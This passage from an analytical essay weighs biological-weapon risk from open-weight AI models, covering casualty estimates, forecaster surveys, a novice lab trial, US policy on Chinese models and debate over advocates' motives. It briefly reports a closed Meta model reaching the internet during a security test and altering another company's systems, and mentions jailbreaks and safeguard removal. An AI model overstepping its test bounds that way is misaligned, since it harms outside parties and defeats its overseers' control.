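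Righetti's estimate of expected deaths rises from 2,000 to 14,000 a year with AI's help. The added 12,000 is about an eighth of Greenblatt's figure, but much of the difference comes from how each of them summarises the uncertainty. Righetti reports the median of many simulations, whose results with AI's help range from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. A few very high results pull the average well above the median. If the results roughly follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the averages are about 8,000 deaths a year without AI's help and 58,000 with it, an increase of 50,000, or half of Greenblatt's estimate. Righetti also leaves out states and larger groups.

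Six experts and five superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. Their median estimates rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent a year, and from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths. That is close to Righetti's answer, but the reviewers had just studied his model, so their estimates were not independent.

The weakest input in both estimates is the number of people who would try. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, yet there are fewer than a couple of dozen recorded biological attacks in history. Steph Batalis, a researcher at CSET, told the magazine that with so few cases it is hard to say whether a lack of knowledge is the barrier.

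Companies that run models on their own servers can collect some evidence about how many people would try to make bioweapons. According to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, Anthropic described five cases in September 2026 in which it blocked scientists who had used its Claude chatbot for worrying biological research. Such research does not show that the scientists intended to kill anyone. Nobody could compile a similar report about people who run downloaded weights on their own machines, so open models make the number of attempts harder to estimate and may also increase it.

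### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey in which 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work.

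The increase of 1.2 percentage points is larger than the one in Greenblatt's estimate, but the epidemics could be much smaller. If each killed 100,000 people, the added deaths would average 1,200 a year. They would reach Greenblatt's 100,000 a year if the average epidemic killed about eight million people.

Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the forecasts implied that the yearly risk was already about 1.5 per cent.

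The institute also asked about safeguards. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza, the median expert expected a yearly risk of 1.25 per cent. The figure fell to 0.4 per cent if leading developers had to keep their weights private and prevent jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), and DNA suppliers were legally required to screen customers and orders. This supports the view that closed weights could help save lives. But the combined figure doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from DNA screening, which would not restrict openness.

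### Novices in a laboratory

Between June and August 2025, Active Site, a non-profit, tested whether AI models could help beginners with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes the trial, in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that together modelled the making of a virus. The organisers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The assessors did not know which participants had used AI.

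Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and got further through the intermediate steps, but in the full sample the difference was not statistically significant for any single task. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

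So few people finished that the trial had only a 73 per cent chance of detecting even a threefold increase in the odds of completing the core tasks. Righetti's scenario requires AI to enable another 10 per cent of graduates to make a virus. The trial's best estimate is far below that, but the upper end of its range for the core tasks, a 2.6-fold increase from 6.6 per cent, would just reach it. The organisers made the work easier than a real attack by supplying a laboratory and materials and dividing the work into separate tasks. But a determined attacker might take longer than eight weeks and be better at using AI.

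Righetti, who helped run the trial, writes in GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effect. He recommends repeating them every six months.

By contrast, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four computer-based tests in Zhang's study that included an expert comparison. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. People who cannot judge an answer or ask a good follow-up question may therefore not get everything a model can offer, though better models could reduce this problem.

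### How the trial changed the forecasts

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters before and after they learned the results of the Active Site trial. The median forecaster had expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and virologists overestimated the most.

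Before seeing the results, the forecasters gave a median chance of 0.3 per cent that a human-caused outbreak would kill at least 100,000 people or cost $1 trillion in 2028. The 65 who answered again lowered their median to 0.2 per cent. AI had already matched the virologists on the written test by the time of the first survey, yet this panel's forecast was far below the 1.5 per cent that the earlier experts had predicted if AI did so. The panels and definitions differed somewhat, but the comparison suggests that the earlier experts had given too much weight to a test score.

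The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25 per cent of the AI group succeeded and only 5 per cent of the internet group did. In that case, their median estimate of the risk rose to 0.7 per cent, an increase of 0.4 percentage points. If each outbreak killed 30 million people, that increase would mean 120,000 expected deaths a year, close to Greenblatt's estimate. Thirty million is probably too high for an average outbreak, since the forecast includes much smaller ones. The forecast also includes laboratory accidents. So Greenblatt's estimate looks reasonable, if somewhat high, for a model that makes novices five times as likely to succeed, but much too high for one that helps as little as those in the 2025 trial.

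The medians agreed, but individual forecasts differed widely. In the first survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the total risk at 0.005 per cent (one in 20,000) or less, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more. On the lowest forecasts, AI's contribution could easily be smaller than one in 30,000, the probability at which the expected deaths from a pandemic that kills 30 million equal 1,000 certain deaths. Biology might then not rank first. The range of forecasts narrowed considerably after the forecasters saw the trial results and one another's answers.

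The reassuring trial result is also becoming outdated. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by researchers from SecureBio and the American research institute RAND, reviews the participants' conversations with the models and reports that the models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The participants' lack of hands-on skill was therefore not the only reason they failed, and a new trial might well find a larger benefit. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), also from SecureBio, goes further and argues that biosecurity professionals rely too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. The argument is plausible, but a trial with current models would be more convincing, especially as the experts in Parry and colleagues' survey overestimated how well novices would do.

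### What current open-weight models can do

Greenblatt's figure applies only if open models give amateurs significant help. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a new model called Beam with open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. On a written test of practical laboratory knowledge about human pathogens, all the models beat the reference score for human experts, scoring 48.3 to 61 per cent. The comparison is approximate because the experts answered only questions in their own specialties. Beam's developer still rates the model's effect on the risk of biological weapons as "Limited".

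When OpenAI published its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (James Zhang, 2026). *BioTIER* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models lag the best closed ones by four months. In April 2026, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5, a closed OpenAI model, outscored every expert on SecureBio's written biology tests. If the four-month lag applies to biology, open models would have reached that level by about August 2026.

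These scores may understate what an attacker could get from a model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that standard tests give only a lower limit on the worst-case abilities of a model that users can train further. Open models also start with weaker safeguards. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models, and even the open-weight model with the highest refusal rate refused fewer than half of the dangerous biological requests.

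But the scores could also make a model seem more dangerous than it is. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far such tests are from an estimate of real-world risk, and the Active Site trial showed how large the gap can be. Open models published in late 2026 are probably better at biology than the closed models that novices used in mid-2025, but it is still uncertain whether they are good enough to count as significant help. The British and American governments' joint assessment of Kimi K3, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), dealt with hacking, so it does not settle the question.

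Greenblatt's comparison with a world without such open models is also becoming less realistic. *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* (Hall) describes the growing popularity of Chinese open models as exposing the limits of safeguards that developers control. In October 2026 Moonshot announced an even stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and promised to publish its weights on 4 November (Franzen 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). The 100,000 deaths are the expected toll of all such releases together. If several dangerous models are already available, stopping one more of similar ability prevents few of those deaths, and an American ban would not recall the Chinese models.

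Developers use this comparison. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that the model it assessed performed no better on biological and chemical tests than comparable open models. This is good evidence that one release adds little risk, but it does not account for the cumulative risk from many such releases.

It is also doubtful that closed models have the good safeguards Greenblatt's comparison relies on. In Zhang's study of novices, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information despite the models' safeguards. If closed models are easier to misuse, a ban on open weights would prevent fewer deaths.

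### What the benefits would have to be worth

Greenblatt needs to know how much economic value open weights add and how much they reduce the risk of takeover, but he measures neither. He doubts that the economic gain is large enough to matter, and he says he will not fully justify his view of the safety benefit. James Zhang lists wider access for researchers and the decentralisation of power as benefits of open weights, but does not estimate their value either. Righetti and the Forecasting Research Institute set out to estimate only the harm.

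Economists could measure some of the benefit of releasing a model, which is what people would lose if they could use it only through a company's servers. A student who asks a chatbot for help with an essay would lose almost nothing, but a hospital that is not allowed to send patient records elsewhere might be unable to use the model at all. Adding up these losses would be laborious, but it would require far less guesswork than estimating the number of future bioterrorists.

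The benefit to safety research is harder to value. Counting the studies that needed a large model's weights, as Greenblatt's commenter roughly tried to do, would show whether researchers use the weights, but not whether their results make a takeover less likely. The benefit of decentralising power is even harder to value, because it may come mainly from preventing abuses that would otherwise happen decades from now.

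The benefits needed to offset the risk also depend on other defences. If DNA screening and removing virology from training data together cut the risk by nine-tenths, Greenblatt's estimate of the loss would fall to between $10 billion and $100 billion a year. Open weights would then need to add only about 0.01 to 0.1 per cent to economic output to offset it. People who value openness therefore have a strong reason to support screening, which no American law required in early 2026, according to Transformer.

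## Whether biology was chosen for its danger or for its force as an argument

Greenblatt's estimate of expected deaths is a reason to rank biology first among possible misuses of open models. But he published it in mid-2025, about two years after biology had become the usual example, and people who used the example earlier seldom explained why they chose it. Karnofsky is a partial exception. His *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) proposed a policy built around chemical and biological weapons, and three months later he published a second paper on how to choose other dangers.

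Karnofsky wrote both papers as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He had earlier co-founded Open Philanthropy, the foundation that 1a3orn suspected of paying for advocacy. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

### Karnofsky's worked example

In an if-then commitment, a company or government decides in advance that if a model turns out to have a certain capability, its developer must delay the model until certain protections are in place. Karnofsky calls the capability a tripwire. In his example, a model crosses the tripwire if it can advise an attacker well enough to give them a substantial chance, say above 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He imagines an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and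 six months, but no relevant expertise. The developer could then offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get this advice, and would have to store the weights where terrorists were very unlikely to reach them.

Karnofsky says little about why he chose this example. He calls chemical and biological weapons a "commonly discussed risk" and cites government statements that mention them. He drafted his own commitment instead of quoting a company's because he wanted "a relatively clear example", without the commercial and legal aims that shape company policies. That is only weak evidence about why he chose weapons. Weapons probably do make a clearer example, though, because it is easy to explain what the model would have to do, and an experimenter could compare people who have the model with people who have only search engines and textbooks.

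Familiarity cannot fully explain the choice of biology, because the government statements he cites also mention other dangers. President Biden's 2023 executive order referred to powerful hacking and to models that evade human control, and a declaration by 29 countries mentioned cybersecurity alongside biotechnology.

He does try to win over people who disagree about AI, but he does so by making the commitment conditional. People who expect dangerous models soon would expect it to bring protections soon, while people who think such models will never arrive would expect it to require little more than testing. That approach would also work if the tripwire were hacking.

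Karnofsky devotes two paragraphs to open models. He sees a case for a rule against publishing any model that crosses the weapons tripwire, because anyone can strip the safeguards from public weights. He adds that some catastrophic risks might justify tighter security for a closed model but not giving up the benefits of public weights. He writes that it is an open question whether any such commitment makes sense for open models.

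Karnofsky thought that openness raises the level of danger needed to justify a restriction, but he did not claim that biological weapons meet that higher standard. If he had chosen biology to defeat the case for openness, he would probably have made that claim.

He also thinks if-then commitments suit a few discrete catastrophes better than harms that build up over many small incidents, which he would handle by noticing them and reacting. This leaves out fraud and most other everyday misuse for a practical reason, not because openness makes such harms acceptable. The reasoning is weaker for open models because the developer cannot withdraw the weights after a release, although banks and police can still react.

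### How the second paper chose its dangers

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, notes that companies had published tripwires without explaining how they arrived at them, though he does not blame them for publishing quickly. He proposes five criteria:

1. A plausible account connects the capability to a risk that society does not already face.
2. Reducing the risk could require difficult protections, since a cheap fix needs no elaborate commitment.
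3. Without those protections, there is a substantial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion, or at least a real chance of one costing more than $100 billion.
4. The description is precise enough to guide the hardest tests that anyone could realistically run.
5. The capability might emerge fairly soon.

Six capabilities met them well enough to make his provisional list.

| Capability | Damage Karnofsky considers possible | How strong he thinks the case is |
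|---|---|---|
| Helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon | Trillions of dollars, by comparison with Covid-19 | Plausible |
| Helping a moderately resourced state develop more advanced versions | Significantly more than a natural pandemic | Plausible |
| Making professional persuasion far more cost-effective | Hard to quantify, but could undermine elections | At least plausibly strong enough |
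| Raising such a state's hacking to the level of the top intelligence services | Hard to estimate | Probably weaker than for some of the others |
| Greatly speeding up the discovery or use of software flaws | Tens of billions of dollars a year | Probably weaker than for some of the others |
| Automating AI research | No figure, though some people fear extinction | Speculative and highly debatable |

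Biology was chosen mainly for the severity of the harm it could cause. The dollar floors, $10 billion and $100 billion, are 10 and 100 times the $1 billion in the California and New York laws, and Karnofsky writes that this criterion narrows the field significantly. He excludes fraud because he expects banks to respond to early incidents with better detection, perhaps using the same kind of AI, before the losses become enormous. NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that cost an estimated $10 billion, would only just reach the lower floor, while an AI-assisted pandemic would exceed the higher one at least tenfold.

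But his threshold measures severity in money, so a danger can qualify without killing anyone. He also wants protections to prevent more expected damage than they cost, including losses from delaying useful applications. That is in principle an expected-harm test, though he has no reliable probabilities to put into it.

Testability also mattered. Karnofsky lists persuasion without estimating the damage it could do, and says he chose his particular version of it partly because researchers could measure it. They could compare the cost of changing a vote by AI chat with the cost of doing so by television advertising or canvassing. An equally serious harm that was harder to measure might have been left out.

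Neither paper uses persuasiveness as a criterion. It could still have influenced Karnofsky indirectly, because he drew his threat models partly from conversations with company teams and with the American and British AI safety institutes, and his four broad domains cover nearly all earlier proposals. If those people had emphasised biology because it made a good argument, his method would have passed on their emphasis. But he was willing to call hacking, a popular example, weak, which is evidence that he did not simply copy them. His doubts about hacking are now outdated, since by 2026 it was one of the main reasons American officials gave for worrying about open models.

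### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the best American ones. Within days the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban leading Chinese models, citing cybersecurity, according to an Axios report described in Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*.

Soon afterwards, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also accused Moonshot of building K3 by distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs (Stout 2026, *Open Models, Closed Minds*). He said that Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable this way on an industrial scale and had used export-controlled chips in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries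 (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*).

In *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, published in Just Security, a former State Department official makes a broader case that does not mention biological weapons. The official cites American government tests which found that Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions and are unusually easy to hijack with hidden instructions. One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. The official also objects that the Chinese military uses such models and that they are displacing American open-source developers.

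Neither do the headline findings of the joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published on 20 November. In outline, the five findings are:

1. American companies already use Chinese open models widely, and much of that use is hard to track.
2. The models are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and the United States has no competitive open alternative.
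3. Much of their apparent progress comes from capabilities that Chinese developers extracted from American models.
4. China distributes them deliberately to make other countries dependent, and has begun to charge for them.
5. The risks are growing, and ordinary tests may miss differences in how the models behave.

The chairmen compare the models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. Their examples of the danger involve hacking. The newest model from Zhipu, another Chinese company, could reportedly build complete cyberattacks about as well as an American model that its developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They also cite reports that an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks with a tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is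 Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the investigation focused on where the models come from, how companies acquire them, how developers train them and whether those developers copied American models.

Biology is central to a different document from 2026, the policy framework at uncensorable.ai. A summary titled *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* considers what the United States could do if Chinese open models helped people build bioweapons. Its evidence includes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 made people 2.53 times as good at tasks related to acquiring a bioweapon. It also cites the illegal biological laboratory that police found in a Las Vegas house in January 2026, which makes the danger vivid but is not evidence about AI. The summary proposes four classes of intervention. All but the highest would apply only if the government had concluded,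 for instance after standardised tests, that open models pose an unacceptable risk.

| Ground for limits | House joint report | Export-control debate | uncensorable.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Hacking, and flaws that tests may miss | Hacking, hijacking and military use | Covered, but not the main worry |
| Dependence | A deliberate Chinese strategy | Use that American firms would find hard to unwind | Not a stated reason |
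| Copying of US models | One of the five findings | The main charge against Moonshot | Not a stated reason |
| Competition | No American alternative at the same price | Displacement of American open developers | Not a stated reason |
| Biology | Not in the headline findings | Rarely the main argument | The main reason |

The competition argument has the least to do with mass casualties. Dean Ball, who by then worked for OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in more advanced ones. Stout replies that this is the normal effect of competition on an expensive product. He thinks the plausible complaint is about trade, but he doubts that too, because a laboratory that gives its models away can hardly raise prices later to recover its losses. Kimi K3's licence weakens this last point, because a company with revenue above $20 million a year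 must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before selling access to the model.

### What the government had restricted by December 2026

Congress had acted against one Chinese developer, DeepSeek. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, describes a prohibition on AI from DeepSeek and High Flyer, the investment firm behind it. Section 6604 of the same act keeps DeepSeek off the intelligence agencies' systems, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Section 1532 prohibition also covers defence contractors and successor models.

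These laws limit what the government and its suppliers may use. They don't prevent an ordinary American company from downloading a Chinese model, and neither does the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. Zhipu was already on that list. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of October, the administration had not added any Chinese developer to it for distillation. New rules in November restricted remote access to advanced American chips and servers, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (ABC News, 2026). These rules could make the next Chinese model harder to train, but they don't restrict weights that are already published.

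Other measures were still proposals. The chairmen's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Officials had also discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes this as a way to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

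The most abrupt restriction of the year applied to closed models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Both models returned on 1 July. The government could enforce the restriction because the models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled.

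### Whether the advocates needed mass casualties

Critics did not need a mass-casualty argument to get Chinese models out of sensitive government systems, and they might not need one for a wider ban on commercial services. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky nationwide because Russian law could compel the company to help Russia's intelligence services. Just Security presents this ban as a template for barring American firms from hosting Chinese AI.

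Kaspersky's product was proprietary, however, and a free file has more legal protection. Stout notes that American export rules generally do not cover software that is freely available to anyone. The main emergency sanctions statute exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. These protections depend on the type of item, regardless of how many people it might kill.

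Many of those who wanted limits on Chinese models supported open American ones, so the episode is an imperfect test of the severity argument. The House chairmen want an American open-weight programme. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models while publicising the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Distrust of a foreign supplier is enough reason to avoid its model, but it does not justify stopping an American university from publishing a model of its own.

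A defender of the severity argument can also point out that less serious grounds had led only to milder restrictions. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter in July defending access to downloadable models, and nearly 200 start-ups opposed broad limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not sign but also opposed a blanket ban, preferring controls based on a model's capability and risk of misuse, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls*. Evidence of an imminent pandemic might have overcome this resistance, but much of it was about cost and competition, and weights would still have been hard to recall, whatever the danger.

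### Regulating everyday harms

Some people would regulate open models without waiting for a catastrophe or citing one. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that the ordinary use of AI models poses "significant, likely and foreseeable risks", and that developers should therefore have to reduce those risks to an acceptable level, whether or not they publish the weights. He objects that the administration's voluntary safety reviews apparently exclude open models.

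MacCarthy's best example concerns two versions of a Meta model. During a security test, Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, reached the internet through a misconfiguration and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in letting the company skip the tests on that version just because anyone will be able to download it. Nobody died in the incident, and his argument doesn't depend on a risk of death.

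He calls a general ban on open models a terrible idea, but he would ban any model that fails its assessment. Determined users might still find a copy. He compares such a ban with gun control, which he thinks improves public safety even though some criminals keep their guns. Most people get models from hosting sites or cloud companies, and an American ban could apply to those.

This is a coherent alternative to a severity threshold, and it avoids the odd result that developers could ignore separate frauds, however many there were. It fits well with a duty to test, which places little burden on users. It is less convincing as a case for a ban, because MacCarthy does not say how much everyday harm a model may cause before it fails. He also dismisses the problem of removable safeguards too quickly. He notes that people can get around the safeguards of closed models by distilling or fine-tuning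 them, but a company can watch for that and close the accounts, which it cannot do once people have downloaded the weights.

Even MacCarthy uses a pandemic example to illustrate the removal of safeguards. He describes a researcher who, to demonstrate the danger, told a modified Chinese model that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked it how to make poliovirus. The model answered, but the anecdote doesn't establish that the answer was correct or more useful than what a library could provide.

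### Securitization theory

The political scientist Ole Wæver introduced the idea of securitization in the 1990s and developed it with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, a speaker makes a "securitizing move" by presenting an issue as an existential threat to something people value, such as a state, and claiming that the threat justifies measures outside normal politics. The issue is securitized only if the audience accepts the claim.

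In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Goldsmith calls the danger of open models speeding up work on biological weapons largely neglected, with potentially existential consequences that could match or exceed those of a general nuclear war. His language fits the theory, but he wants cooperation between the United States and China, which is ordinary diplomacy. Karnofsky's commitments fit even less well, because he wants companies and regulators to agree on routine rules before any emergency. The House chairmen's comparison with Huawei is closer in tone, but the danger they describe is to American networks and industry rather than to human survival.

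The theory helps separate three questions that people often run together: who called biology an existential threat, what exceptional measure they wanted and whether the audience agreed. The United States had no general ban on open models by December 2026, so the biological case against them had not won the audience's agreement there.

Securitization theory cannot establish that anyone was insincere, so an accusation of bad faith needs other evidence. Buzan and his co-authors study what people say in public and how others respond, and they set aside both the speaker's private beliefs and whether the threat is real. A frightened virologist and a lobbyist protecting a market could give the same speech, and both would be making a securitizing move.

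### What people say about their motives

The uncensorable.ai framework gives the most direct explanation for the choice of biology. In the notes to its summary, the author says they "framed this around biorisk because that's where I'm most concerned". The author adds that the interventions apply to any form of misuse, including hacking, and that many readers will probably worry less about biology. Someone who had chosen the example mainly to persuade readers would have little reason to mention this.

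An earlier essay by the same author, *The Open-Weight Problem*, urges people who associate AI biosecurity with closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI to pay at least as much attention to open ones. This suggests that the author's concern about open models grew out of a concern about biosecurity. But the policy applies the same measures to every kind of misuse, so it could stay in place even if biological risk no longer justified it, as one would expect if another example could have served as well as biology.

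Such statements have limits because people don't always know why one example came to mind before another, and someone who chose an argument cynically would be unlikely to admit it.

Research on persuasion offers little support for the idea that advocates needed a catastrophe to win over the public. In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people. Headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about catastrophe, but participants remained much more worried about immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi did not ask which danger would justify restricting open models, and they did not look separately at programmers and scientists, the audience that supposedly had the high threshold. A much better test would be to describe the same restriction to software developers and vary only the harm.

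### Weak evidence and commercial interest

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, has raised both of these objections. Farahany (2025) summarises them for her students at Duke in *The AI Control Paradox, Open Source Models*. Policymakers often cite an MIT exercise in which students used chatbots to explore how to cause a pandemic, but Ho points out that much of the information was on Wikipedia. In other research, scientists found toxic compounds with AI models much simpler than those policymakers wanted to regulate. He would first collect reports of actual harm, as regulators do for medicines.

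Farahany's teaching materials show how people can exaggerate such evidence as they repeat it. For a debate exercise, she told students assigned to argue for restriction that the MIT students had designed "blueprints for novel bioweapons" in an hour. In fact, the MIT students had only asked existing chatbots questions, and no one tested whether the answers would have helped. Farahany also gave her class Ho's rebuttal, so she wasn't hiding the weakness. But the stronger version is more useful in a debate, and people who encounter only that version will overestimate the evidence.

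Ho also suggests that some calls for regulation protect profitable businesses rather than the public. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that sells access to a closed model gains when governments restrict free competitors. Karnofsky was right to disclose his connection with two such companies. Nvidia, which MacCarthy credits with helping to lead the campaign against restrictions, also has a commercial interest, since it sells the chips that open models run on.

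Commercial interest explains a preference for restriction better than it explains the choice of biology. In 2026, people worried about competition used other arguments, such as the theft of American technology. Biology is also an inconvenient argument for a company that sells closed models, because it could lead governments to ask whether those models are safe.

Ho's most useful point may be that people prefer different policies because they fear different things. Someone worried mainly about bias will want researchers to be able to examine the weights, while someone worried about catastrophe will want to keep the weights private. If so, a person's favourite example may reveal which policy they already prefer, but it may equally be the reason they prefer it.

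### The best case for each explanation

Several facts suggest that advocates chose biology for its danger. Many were biosecurity specialists, and biologists were debating whether to publish dangerous findings long before language models could be downloaded. Advocates also called for screening synthetic DNA, which does not restrict publication, and companies added biological safeguards to closed models, so the concern extended beyond openness. Karnofsky estimated that a pandemic would do far more damage than a cyberattack. Greenblatt expected open models to cause a very large number of deaths from biological threats but still advised against campaigning against open models, which would be strange if the deaths were a pretext.

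Advocates may instead have chosen biology for its force as an argument. On this view, they had several worries and learned which one persuaded people, though this need not mean that anyone lied. Gopal and colleagues accepted that only great destructive power could outweigh the benefits of spreading a dual-use technology, and Karnofsky thought restricting open models might need a stronger justification than restricting closed ones. By that standard, fraud and abuse images are weak arguments for restriction, however common they are. Advocates also spoke confidently about biology before anyone had run a controlled trial, and a weak study became a standard citation. By 2026, when distrust of China provided another basis for restricting many of the same models, most of the argument was about hacking, copying and dependence.

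That change would strongly support the second explanation only if the same advocates had dropped biology when a better argument came along. The officials and members of Congress who led the campaign against Chinese models were mostly newcomers to the dispute with different worries, not the researchers who had written about pandemics in 2023, and the uncensorable.ai author, at least, kept the biology argument.

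Some people probably chose biology for its danger, some for its force as an argument, and some for both. A specialist may choose it because it is the worst danger, while a policy adviser may repeat it because people will listen to it. Biology can also dominate the debate without anyone picking it for effect, for example if ten researchers each study a different danger and officials invite only the one who works on pandemics.

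### Why a persuasive reason can be true

Biology could have been chosen for both its danger and its force as an argument. The possibility of a million deaths makes a pandemic a high priority and a forceful argument, so its force is no evidence that the danger is false. Similarly, a doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking will probably mention lung cancer before stained teeth, because cancer is worse and therefore more persuasive, and the doctor's wish to persuade does not make the risk less real.

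An advocate's choice to lead with biology says little about their motives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 per cent of advocates who care most about the danger would lead with biology, and so would 90 per cent of those who mainly want a winning argument. Learning that someone leads with biology then leaves the odds between the two motives unchanged. Now suppose that 60 per cent of the first group also press for DNA screening, but only 20 per cent of the second group do. Learning that an advocate presses for screening then triples the odds of the first motive relative to the second.

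Motives matter most when outsiders cannot check the evidence, as with the material that biosecurity researchers withheld in 2023. In such cases, it is fair to ask who pays a specialist and what else that person has recommended. Motives matter less for a published trial, which anyone can judge without knowing what the researchers hoped to find.
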